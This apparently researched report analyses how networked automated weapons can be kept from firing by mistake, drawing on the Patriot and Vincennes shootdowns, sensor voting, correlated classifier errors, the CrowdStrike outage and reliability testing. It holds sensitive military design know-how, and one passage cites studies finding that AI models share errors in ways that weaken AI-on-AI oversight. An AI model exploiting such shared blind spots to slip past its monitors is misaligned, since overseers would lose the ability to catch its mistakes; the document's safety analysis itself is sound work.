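Expiring permission is useful only if the weapon can verify that an order is genuine. The sender's computer combines the order with a secret key to produce a short code, which it sends with the order. The weapon repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and compares the results. If an enemy forges the order or interference changes part of it, the codes almost certainly won't match. A timestamp or serial number in the order lets the weapon reject a valid order that someone has recorded and sent again.

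The US Department of Defense recommends further checks in its guide. Each weapon should have a unique identifier and ignore arming and firing commands that do not contain it, so that an order meant for one gun is less likely to fire its neighbours. Firing should require at least two separate messages in the right sequence, each produced by a separate action by the controller. The weapon should also reject any command that isn't valid in its current mode.

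The Hornet shootdown shows the value of the two-message rule, because an order to ready the launchers also released them to fire. If firing had needed a separate order, the tactical director's order would only have readied the launchers, as intended. Authentication alone would not have prevented the shootdown, since the order was genuine, as was the captain's order on Gettysburg.

Strict checking can also be dangerous, because a turret with an outdated key will reject an order to cease fire. Designers could require weaker proof for a stop order than for an order to fire, but an enemy could then try to disarm the weapon with forged stop orders. Having permission to fire expire unless it is renewed avoids this problem, since a gun that can't authenticate its renewals stops anyway.

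Tracks need to be checked, as orders do. A gun that must find the target with its own camera or radar before firing is protected from many false tracks on the data link. The second sensor works best if it detects targets by a different physical principle from the first. Interference between Patriot radars misled two batteries even though each had its own radar. A camera pointed at the same part of the sky would have shown either empty sky or a Hornet fighter.

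The confirming sensor must also be able to report that it has found nothing suitable. According to Hawley, the Patriot interceptor homed in on the Hornet after finding no missile. A turret's camera could make a similar mistake if it searched a wide area around the false track and accepted the first object it found. A narrower search reduces this risk but may miss a real drone when the position reported by the radar is slightly out of date. The network should therefore send the time of each measurement with the track.

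Requiring confirmation gives up one of the main benefits of a network. A launcher that must confirm a target with its own radar can't engage a missile still below its horizon, which is why the US Navy built ships that can fire using each other's data. The loss is much smaller for a machine-gun turret with a range of one kilometre, except in fog or cloud.

### Two sensors out of three

Instead of giving one sensor a veto, a designer can fit three and require any two to agree. Suppose that each of them wrongly labels a harmless object as hostile 0.1 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that a particular pair makes the same mistake is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of a wrong majority is

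3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ = 0.000003

or about 3 in a million.

If 5 percent of each sensor's false alarms come from a cause that affects all three, as in the beta-factor model, that cause alone produces a false majority with a probability of 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. Independent errors add 3 × 0.00095², or about 0.0000027. The total is about 5 in 100,000, nearly 18 times the rate for independent sensors.

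| Share of false alarms common to all three sensors | False majorities per million harmless objects | Improvement over one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 334-fold |
| 1% | 13 | 77-fold |
| 5% | 53 | 19-fold |
| 20% | 202 | 5-fold |
| 100% | 1,000 | None |

Even at 5 percent, voting is well worth having. In the earlier example with 4,000 friendly tracks for each hostile one, it would raise the share of hostile labels that are correct from 20 percent to about 83 percent, compared with 99 percent if errors were independent.

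Shared errors remain a problem even with better sensors. They cause more wrong majorities than independent errors do whenever the shared fraction is larger than about three times the false-alarm rate, or 0.3 percent here. If engineers cut each sensor's false-alarm rate to a tenth without changing the shared fraction, wrong majorities would become about ten times rarer, compared with a hundred times rarer if all errors were independent.

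Voting also affects how many threats the system misses. If three independent sensors each detect 99 percent of drones, the system would miss 3 in 10,000 by majority vote, compared with 1 in 100 with a single sensor. If fog reduced each sensor's detection rate to 80 percent, the system would still detect about 90 percent of drones by majority vote, but only 51 percent if all three sensors had to agree. In practice, fog would probably affect two cameras in the same way, so a second camera would add less than these figures suggest.

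### Whether separate programs make separate mistakes

Three copies of one program all contain the same errors. In N-version programming, several teams instead write the program separately from one specification, and the computer follows the majority result. Researchers first proposed this method in 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The method's benefit depends largely on how independently the programs fail.

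*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a 1984 test in which 27 students each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, based on a problem from an aerospace company. Nine of the students were at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fitted inside a circle, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. It had to pass 200 random test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on another million cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

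The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed in about 700 of every million cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. Such shared failures occurred 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together.

According to the published counts, if three of the 27 programs are picked at random, at least two of them fail on the same case about 37 times in a million on average. If failures were independent, this would happen about once in a million. Voting among three programs would therefore have cut the failure rate roughly 19-fold, rather than the more than 600-fold expected with independent failures.

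About half of the faults involved more than one program, and these shared faults were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Even programs from different universities shared faults. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are simply harder, so people working independently make the same mistakes there.

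The experiment had limits. The longest program had 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. A program "failed" if any of its 241 results was wrong. Only one of those results was the decision to launch, so there could have been far fewer wrong launches than failures. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how the programs were developed would do little to prevent shared failures.

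An automated turret relies on trained classifiers as well as written rules, and different classifiers can share errors too. Much of the recent evidence comes from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on one set of tests, covering 349 models, and 60 percent of the time on another, covering 71. Chance would produce about half those rates or less. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as models improved.

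When models tend to make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

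There is also some evidence from images. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three separately trained models that read pictures and text confidently gave the same wrong answer while ignoring the relevant part of the picture. The model from which a classifier is built can matter too. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that the performance of text classifiers on different tasks rose and fell together according to which general-purpose model they had been built from. Two turret classifiers from different companies could be built from the same general-purpose model without their buyers knowing.

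These experiments are a reason not to assume that two classifiers make independent errors just because different suppliers trained them separately. Their percentages shouldn't be applied to a turret, though, because the experiments didn't involve drones in fog. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) recommends measuring shared error directly. For turrets, that would mean running both classifiers on the same recordings of birds, friendly aircraft and attack drones and counting how often both were wrong. A camera and a radar would probably share fewer errors than two classifiers using the same camera, although a friendly drone of the same size and speed as a Shahed could fool both.

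Designers must also decide what a system should do when its sensors or programs disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, which turned red if the programs' results differed. A stopped train is usually safe. A turret that holds fire whenever its sensors disagree protects friendly aircraft but may let an attack drone reach a power station.

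### Dividing the network and staging its updates

Because some errors will get past every check, designers can also limit how many weapons one error reaches. Suppose they divide the 200 turrets into ten groups of 20, each with its own radar feed and control computer, and no group acts on tracks or orders from the others. A false track or a cascade then reaches at most 20 turrets. The groups can still warn each other of approaching drones. A warning would turn the guns in the right direction but not count towards permission to fire.

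Dividing the turrets into ten groups does not protect against an error in software that all ten groups run. Using two different designs of turret, 100 of each, would halve the number of turrets that one such error can affect, but it would not reduce the expected number of accidental firings. In the earlier example, a shared fault fired all 200 turrets once in 5,500 years. Two designs with the same failure rates would have a 100-turret accident about once in 2,750 years. Smaller accidents are still preferable, and if an error shut down all turrets of one design, the other half would keep working. However, the army would have to train people and stock spare parts for both designs, and the Knight and Leveson result suggests that some faults would appear in both.

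Releasing updates in stages, to a few machines first, is a cheaper safeguard. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to the Windows computers that its Falcon software protects, and more than 8 million of them began to crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The file, which described suspicious behaviour for Falcon to look for, relied on 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. The Hacker News (2024) called this mismatch the most prominent of several shortcomings. When Falcon looked for the missing input, it read memory outside its limits and crashed the whole computer.

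CrowdStrike had an automatic check for such files, but the check had a bug and passed this one. According to the company's preliminary review, quoted in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, it had relied on tests from March, on the checking program and on earlier files of the same type that had caused no trouble. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reported that about 99 percent of the affected type of software was back online by 29 July, ten days later. The company's remedies included releasing such files in stages and letting customers control when they received them, according to Cyber Security News' *CrowdStrike Publishes Technical Root Cause Analysis of Faulty Falcon Update* (2024).

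The file was data for an existing program, not a new version of it. Turrets and missile batteries also receive such data, including lists of threats, firing thresholds and training results for new types of drone. The upgrade that made Iron Dome respond to gunfire was largely a change in sensitivity. An army that releases software in stages but sends new thresholds to every turret at once leaves the same gap that CrowdStrike did.

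How much staging helps depends on how quickly a fault appears. The CrowdStrike fault would have shown up on the first few machines. Suppose a classifier error makes a turret fire accidentally once in 1,000 days of operation. If five turrets run the update for a week, that is 35 turret-days, and the chance of seeing the error is 1 − 0.999^35, or about 3 percent. Another two weeks on 50 turrets would raise the chance to a little over half, so nearly half the time the remaining turrets would receive the update with the error still in it.

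Those three weeks matter in a war. When the jet-powered Shahed appeared, a turret still waiting for its new classifier might have missed the drones. Staging also leaves several versions in service together, which causes faults if one version can't read another's messages. A commander can shorten the stages for an urgent update if each turret keeps the previous version and can return to it without the network. The turret needs its own copy because a computer that keeps restarting may not run long enough to download a correction.

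### Automatic pauses

If a chain of firings has begun, the network could stop all its weapons for a few seconds. Stock exchanges pause trading in a similar way. The best-known pause came during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reconstructed from trading records.

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a large investor began using a program to sell 75,000 contracts whose value followed the S&P 500 share index. The program's target was 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster when worried traders and other programs traded more. The contracts lost 5.1 percent in 13 minutes. According to testimony by CME Group, which owns the exchange, they fell 12.75 points in about half a second near the end, which triggered an automatic halt. Trading stopped for five seconds. Prices steadied when it resumed, and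 the contracts rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes.

The pause stopped each sale from setting off others and gave buyers time to return. It is unclear how much of the recovery it caused, since buyers might have returned anyway. Some individual shares and funds, which traded elsewhere, kept falling after the pause. More than 20,000 trades that afternoon took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of minutes earlier. Kirilenko and colleagues therefore favour short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening. A network of weapons would need the same coordination, because pausing one group does little if its neighbours are still reacting to each other.

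A five-second pause did the market little harm, but a jet-powered drone can cross most or all of a turret's range in that time. The obvious trigger for a pause is a sudden burst of firing by many turrets, which a real raid also causes. An enemy who knew about the pause could trigger it with a few cheap decoys and time the main attack to arrive during it.

A pause is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm in false alarms than it allows in real attacks. If real raids set it off 100 times for every false alarm, the average false alarm would have to do more than 100 times as much damage as a five-second gap in a real raid. Advisers to American regulators saw a similar difficulty in markets. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, they thought the five-second halt had worked well but might be too short if serious news lay behind a fall in prices. A longer halt would help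 traders find out what was happening, but it would not help a turret crew whose target had already gone past.

Designers could reduce this drawback by exempting any gun whose own camera has confirmed a drone, so that the pause stops only the guns acting on shared data. Pauses are even better suited to weapons that return fire at ground targets. In the earlier example, two armies' launchers answer each other every ten seconds and fire 30 salvos in five minutes. If each side's launchers had to wait five minutes after a salvo unless a commander released them, there would be only two salvos in that time, one from each side. The enemy's guns might move or fire again during the wait, but someone would have five minutes to find out that the first shot was aimed at a bird before more salvos endangered the people near both batteries.

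## Human operators as the last check

The person watching an automated weapon often has only seconds to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide to step in and operate the right control. Hawley, the Army psychologist who studied the Patriot shootdowns, sees a task for the crew at every step of an engagement. The crew can add outside information while the radar classifies an object, apply the rules of engagement, approve or halt the launch, and abort the missile in flight. Each step is a chance to prevent an error if the crew has time to act.

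### The time available

The timing of the Vincennes's shootdown of an Iranian airliner in 1988 is known in unusual detail, because the ship's Aegis system recorded tracks and many of the crew's button presses. The intervals below come from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

| Interval | Time |
|---|---|
| Radar detection until the captain knew of a possible threat | About 3 minutes |
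| The captain's first knowledge until his decision to fire | 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| Turning the firing key until the first launch | 17 seconds |
| First launch until the hit | 21 seconds |

The captain, Will Rogers, spent most of the 3 minutes 40 seconds directing a gun battle with Iranian boats. General George Crist, then head of US Central Command, judged that Rogers had less than a minute to make the decision.

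Patriot crews may have even less time. Hawley puts the decision time in the Tornado shootdown at under ten seconds, while the RAF's board of inquiry put it at about a minute. They may have counted from different moments, such as when the track first appeared and when it was classified as a missile.

A crew can still abort a missile in flight if the missile accepts an abort command and the crew learn something new before it hits. They have almost no time to stop a gun's first burst. In the two seconds that an operator may need to react, an M2 machine gun fires about 18 rounds and a Phalanx up to 150. The operator of a fast gun can therefore refuse permission beforehand or prevent the next burst, but can do little about the first one.

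*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation devised by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level five the computer acts only if the operator approves, and at level six the operator has a limited time to veto the action. At level seven the computer acts first and then informs the operator, so a level-six weapon that leaves its operator no time to react works like a level-seven one.

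### What the Army found about its Patriot crews

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory to examine the Patriot shootdowns. He was worried about operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". The laboratory's staff spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiry papers, interviewing people at Fort Bliss and watching crews train.

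The two shootdowns made up 18 percent of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war. With so few engagements, this is only a rough guide to how often crews would make such errors, and a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 percent. The 18 percent figure also leaves out the false tracks that crews decided not to fire at.

Hawley traced the errors to choices the Army and its contractors had made years earlier. Designers automated much of the engagement and expected operators to handle whatever the system could not, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. The Army assumed operators would make up for Patriot's known weakness in classifying tracks, but never tested this assumption.

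Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Crews practised fixed routines, and their commanders took good performance in those drills as proof that the crews were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in important positions at the battery's control station and the battalion's command post. An Army board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

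Hawley diagnosed automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy justifies. He did not mainly blame the operators, who had largely done what the Army taught them. His assessment is a case study, so it cannot separate the effects of training and time pressure. The crew that held fire on White's lead aircraft in April 2003 presumably had similar training to the crew that killed White, but it had more time.

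Army instructors began to use incidents like those of 2003 in training and to teach crews how to question a track's classification. The Army also tested a larger team at battalion level to take over firing decisions, because it no longer considered "two people inside a van" enough. But friendly-fire errors were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of new Patriot software, and many of the human problems of 2003 reappeared. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that soldiers left their posts before they became truly proficient.

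### Watching a system that is nearly always right

When Vane asked for help, he described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley argues that no crew can reliably stay alert for long periods when nothing unusual happens. Operators who only monitor a system also know less about what it is doing, and they are slower to notice its mistakes and to take over. Their skills fade too, because the automation does the work that would have kept them in practice.

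More accurate automation makes this problem harder. If a crew receives ten recommendations to fire each night and one in 1,000 is wrong, it will see a wrong one about every 100 nights. If the error rate falls to one in 10,000, the interval grows to 1,000 nights, or nearly three years, and many soldiers may change jobs without ever seeing an error.

The harm from refusals also depends on how accurate the recommendations are. Suppose an operator rejects 90 percent of the wrong recommendations and 1 percent of the correct ones.

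| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Wrong ones rejected, per 1,000 | Correct ones rejected, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 | 10 |

In the last row, the operator lets about 11 real threats through for each wrong engagement prevented. That may do more harm than good if the threats are missiles aimed at a city, so a crew that approves every engagement may be acting sensibly. But such a crew prevents no wrong engagements, so a commander should not count its approval as a safeguard.

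Hawley reached a similar conclusion from experience. He wrote that a weapon supervised by an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The American requirement for "positive human control" never had a clear definition, and decision makers thought little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" was enough to meet it. He still supports automatic fire in some cases, such as a large salvo of ballistic missiles, where operators who trust the system too little could be overwhelmed. For such weapons he wants users who accept that the system can be wrong, crews who have trained on difficult cases, and a development process that lets engineers redesign a system after trying it with its users.

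In 1992, Hawley warned the Army against relying on Patriot's automatic mode. By his own account, a technical specialist on the 2003 investigation read his old paper and told him it had predicted everything that happened. The subject was not new to the Army, which had published his *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (1994) nine years before the shootdowns.

### How the crew of the Vincennes added an error

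The Patriot crews trusted a computer that was wrong. The Vincennes crew had correct data from their computer but acted on worse information instead, and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board.

On 3 July 1988 the airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Vincennes was already fighting the Iranian boats. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that equipment fell over in the control room. Standing orders required American ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the crew had reason to suspect the airliner from the start.

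An operator then selected the airliner on his console to check its IFF signal. This pointed the receiver at the airfield, where it stayed for almost 90 seconds because it did not follow moving aircraft automatically. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day. The operator saw a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and announced that the airliner was an F-14 fighter. The main Aegis system never attached that code to the airliner's track.

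According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the officer coordinating the ship's air defence had a sailor check the flight schedule. The sailor found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the airliner was late.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | A civilian code throughout | A military code that Iranian F-14s used |
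| Height | Climbing throughout, to 12,950 feet at launch | Descending, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | 385 knots at launch | About 445 knots |
| Path | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, just over 3 miles from its centre | Turning off the route into an attack position |
| Type of aircraft | Aegis could not determine this | F-14 fighter |

The captain received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the sailor who relayed track information began to report that it was descending, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. He first reported a descent only 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire. Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending, but the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that view independently.

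The investigators suggested that the sailor might have confused height with range, which really was decreasing. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. Both explanations could be true. One witness also misremembered the airliner's altitude when the missiles hit, putting it at 7,800 feet. It was at 13,500 feet, and fell through 7,800 feet about 33 seconds later.

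Nobody corrected the report before it reached the captain. The large screens in front of him did not show height. His chief adviser on air defence did not look at his own display, which showed the true height. He later said of the sailors, "I had no reason to doubt them." The adviser normally coordinated the ship's air defence, but the captain had moved him to a seat beside his own. Crist thought the move had removed a double check, because the adviser's replacement as coordinator was inexperienced.

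The mistaken identification met some resistance. One officer stood up and called out that the aircraft was possibly commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain had intended to fire at 20 miles but decided not to because the ship had detected no radar signals from the supposed fighter.

About 18 miles away, on the frigate Sides, two sailors thought the aircraft was a civilian pilgrimage flight. Their captain saw that it was climbing and judged it no threat. His reasons included that its course would not bring it near his ship and that an F-14 had little ability to attack ships. People could therefore judge the aircraft correctly from similar data, but the captain of the Sides had less to fear if he was wrong. The investigators' timeline does not record anyone on the Sides passing these judgements to the Vincennes.

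The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. An automatic Aegis might still have fired, because the system could not recognise an airliner and the aircraft was flying towards the ship without answering warnings. The standing orders had also already labelled the aircraft an assumed enemy, and software that fired on that label would have shot it down too. Crist said he would have the labelling order corrected.

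Senior officers also disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought the last report of it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this information alone had decided whether the captain fired. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe said the captain thought he needed clear evidence that the aircraft had *not* come to join the battle, and never received it. Under that rule, an operator who remains in doubt fires. If the rule had required clear evidence of an attack, an operator with the same doubt would have held fire, which would have protected the airliner but could have left the ship open to a real attack.

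The ship's records also show how stress affects even simple actions. In the last minute before the launch, the system prompted the inexperienced air defence coordinator to select a weapon, and he repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons. An operator trying to stop a gun could make the same kind of mistake, which is a reason to give the stop a large, separate control.

### Experiments on automation bias

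Two accidents are too few to show how common automation bias is. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers experiments in which people worked with an AI system's recommendations. Nine studies found automation bias and four did not. In several of the nine, paid online participants did tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Seven studies gave experts a realistic task from their own field. Three of these found much weaker evidence of the bias, and the other four found none.

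The survey suggests that many online participants had no incentive to check the AI's advice. This is encouraging for expert operators, but a lack of incentive does not explain the mistakes of the Patriot crews, who had every reason to avoid killing an ally. They lacked time, suitable training and independent evidence. Experts have an easier job when they work on familiar problems and do not have to decide within seconds.

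*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment closer to air defence. Participants from the US Military Academy and the general public had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary by looking at the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with immediate feedback, each person judged ten more aircraft, five easier ones and then five harder ones. They gave one judgement before receiving advice and another afterwards. The advice supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, with high or low confidence, and it could be right or wrong.

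This design lets researchers count how often people abandon a correct answer because of bad advice, and how often they reject good advice. Researchers can also test whether people defer to machines in particular or to any confident adviser. The distinction matters because the captain of the Vincennes deferred to his crew rather than a computer.

The task is easier than a Patriot operator's in that participants could examine the aircraft's shape and form their own view before they received any advice, while the Patriot crew saw a symbol that already showed the computer's conclusion. Ten judgements in a row also cannot reproduce the effect of months of watching a system that rarely fails.

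### How many weapons one person can supervise

Armed forces want one person to supervise several machines. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, describes a "critical need" for research on how people work with mixed groups of unmanned vehicles. Dividing one operator's attention is especially hard in drone defence, because a jet-powered Shahed crosses a turret's range in about six seconds, so an alert cannot wait while the operator deals with another.

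A simple model gives a sense of the limits. Suppose that during a raid each of *m* turrets raises an alert once a minute, at random times, and the operator needs five seconds to review it. After each review, the next alert comes 60/*m* seconds later on average. The operator is therefore busy for this share of the time:

5 / (5 + 60/*m*) = *m* / (*m* + 12)

The same share of alerts arrives when nobody is free to look at them.

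| Turrets per operator | Alerts that nobody reviews |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 12 | 50% |

If an alert goes unreviewed, a turret that needs approval misses the drone, while a turret that the operator can only veto fires without any human check. These inputs are invented, and the model probably underestimates the share of alerts that would go unreviewed in a real raid, because drones often arrive in groups and several turrets may detect the same one. Halving the review time helps as much as halving the number of turrets. Four turrets would leave 14 percent of alerts unreviewed if each review took two and a half seconds, the same share as two turrets with five-second reviews. But faster reviews may be less careful.

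### When a veto is real

A veto is real if the operator would stop a substantial share of wrong engagements in time, and nominal if the weapon would almost always fire anyway.

| Condition | Real veto | Nominal veto |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons per person | Few enough for the operator to review nearly every alert | Alerts arrive faster than anyone can review them |
| Information | A camera picture or flight data that the operator can check | Only the label that the computer has already assigned |
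| Practice | Regular drills with false targets that the crew must refuse | Drills in which every target is genuine |
| Means of stopping | A switch that cuts the firing circuit without using the network | A message over a link that may have failed |

Independent information has to be easy to see, and someone must have the job of checking it. The true height of Flight 655 was on a screen in front of the captain's adviser, and the crew that shot down White's Hornet could have called up its flight data. After the Vincennes shootdown, the investigators recommended an option to display height on the large screens. Crowe suggested that the screens also show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

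Drills can expose operators to errors that an accurate system rarely makes. Hawley quotes the Defense Science Board's recommendation that Patriot crews train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The crew should not know which targets are false. Instructors should count wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals, or operators may learn to refuse everything. A separate simulator is safer than the combat console, where a crew can mistake a real launch for practice, as happened in Taiwan in 2016.

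If a gun's permission to fire expires unless a remote operator renews it, the gun will stop firing even when the network fails. A soldier beside the gun could use a switch instead, but would need to know what the gun was aiming at.

All of these conditions have to hold for the operator to prevent a wrong engagement, so small weaknesses in each can combine to let many through. Suppose an operator with four turrets is free to review 75 percent of wrong engagements, has independent evidence in 80 percent of those, interprets it correctly 80 percent of the time, and then stops the weapon in time in 90 percent of cases. The operator would prevent about 43 percent of wrong engagements (0.75 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9). Cutting the number of turrets to two would raise this to about 49 percent. Without independent evidence, the share would be close to zero, however high the other three figures were.

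## Testing and approval before use

If an operator can stop only about half of a weapon's wrong engagements, the weapon must rarely start one. Someone therefore has to estimate how often it will fire by accident before a commander lets it fire in automatic mode. Testing can provide this estimate, but it takes a very long time to produce conclusive results when accidents are rare.

### How much a clean record proves

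Suppose that a turret has an unknown probability *p* of firing by accident on any one day, and that testers run it for *n* days without an accident. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were large, the testers would have been very lucky. By convention, statisticians rule out every value of *p* that would give a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies

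(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is almost exactly e^(−*np*). Taking logarithms gives *np* = 2.996, and therefore

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, after *n* trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. In the hypothetical network of 200 turrets, the assumed accident rate was 1 in 100,000 per turret per day. To show that the true rate is no higher, testers would need 300,000 turret-days without an accident, which would take all 200 turrets about four years.

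| Daily rate to be shown | Turret-days without an accident | Time for 200 turrets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 years |
| 1 in 7.3 million | 22 million | 300 years |

The last row is the rate at which the whole network would have a 1 percent chance of an accidental firing each year.

A turret that only just meets the requirement, with a true rate of exactly 1 accident in 100,000 days, has only a 5 percent chance of passing this test by running for 300,000 days without an accident. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, its true rate must be about 28 times lower than the required rate. The testers can still use the results if there is a single accident, but the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so they would need 474,000 turret-days in total, or six and a half years.

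The calculation also assumes that test days resemble days on duty. A turret tested for four years with almost nothing flying past has had little chance to mistake anything for a drone. For classifier errors, counting objects makes more sense than counting days. If a turret sees 100 harmless objects a day, a rate of 1 in 100,000 per day is 1 in 10 million per object. To demonstrate that rate, the turret would have to classify 30 million harmless objects without a mistake.

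Shared faults are much harder to rule out. Running 200 turrets for a day gives 200 chances to find a worn trigger part, but only one chance to find a fault that fires all of them together. After four years, the testers have 300,000 turret-days but only 1,500 network-days. If they have seen no mass firing in that time, they can conclude by the rule of three only that it happens no more than once in 500 days. To show that it happens no more than once in 5,500 years, as in the earlier example, they would have to watch the network for 16,500 years without seeing one.

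A significant change to the design weakens this evidence, because it was collected on the old version. If an army retrains its classifier every month, 200 turrets collect only 6,000 turret-days with each version. A month without an accident shows a rate no higher than 1 in 2,000 per turret per day, so the network could still have an accident every ten days. A new classifier leaves the trigger circuit as it was, so years of evidence about electrical faults still count, provided that the new software has no new way to reach the trigger.

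### The limits of software testing

Two papers published in 1993 used this arithmetic to make a general argument about software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, wrote one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, with aircraft in mind. Aviation regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by the rule of three takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one computer, or 34 years for 10,000 computers running side by side.

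Butler and Finelli considered several ways round the problem. One is to extrapolate from how the time between failures grows as programmers correct errors, but reaching such low rates this way also takes an impractical amount of testing. Another is to run several independently written programs and multiply their failure rates. That works only if the programs fail independently, and Knight and Leveson's experiment had shown that engineers cannot assume they do. Measuring how often the programs fail together would take as long as testing the combined system directly.

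Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked how confident an observer should be about the future after seeing a program run without failure for a time *t*. If the observer began with no useful knowledge of the failure rate, the chance that the program runs without failure for a further time *s* is

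*t* / (*t* + *s*)

When *s* equals *t*, this is one half. Four clean years for the turret network are therefore only an even bet on four more.

| Clean years so far | Chance that the next year is also clean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

The argument is strongest for the lowest rates. A turret's limit of 1 in 100,000 per day is about 4 in 10 million per hour, roughly 400 times the rate allowed for the airliner. An army with hundreds of turrets and several years to test them could just about demonstrate that the turrets meet this limit. Testing alone could not demonstrate a low enough rate for the whole network or for a mass firing.

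### Other kinds of evidence

Engineers who accept this still approve aircraft, reactors and railways, because they don't rely on testing alone. Among other evidence, they use experience with earlier designs. If they can justify treating an older turret's record as equal to *m* clean days of the new one, the upper limit falls to 3/(*n* + *m*). If 200,000 turret-days of earlier experience counted, the 200 turrets would need 500 more days instead of 1,500. The earlier experience counts only if it is relevant to the new design. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this reasoning but doubted that experience with other products could ever support an extremely low rate. The Army's confidence in Patriot after 1991 rested partly on an earlier war, in which the system faced different conditions.

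For a small enough part, engineers can replace testing with proof. The rule for a permission circuit might be that current reaches the trigger only if the safety switch is on, the latest permission is less than five seconds old and the barrel is outside every prohibited sector. A program can check every possible combination of inputs and states against that rule. Proof also works for moderately large software. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the roughly 8,700 lines of C in seL4, the core of an operating system, match its specification.

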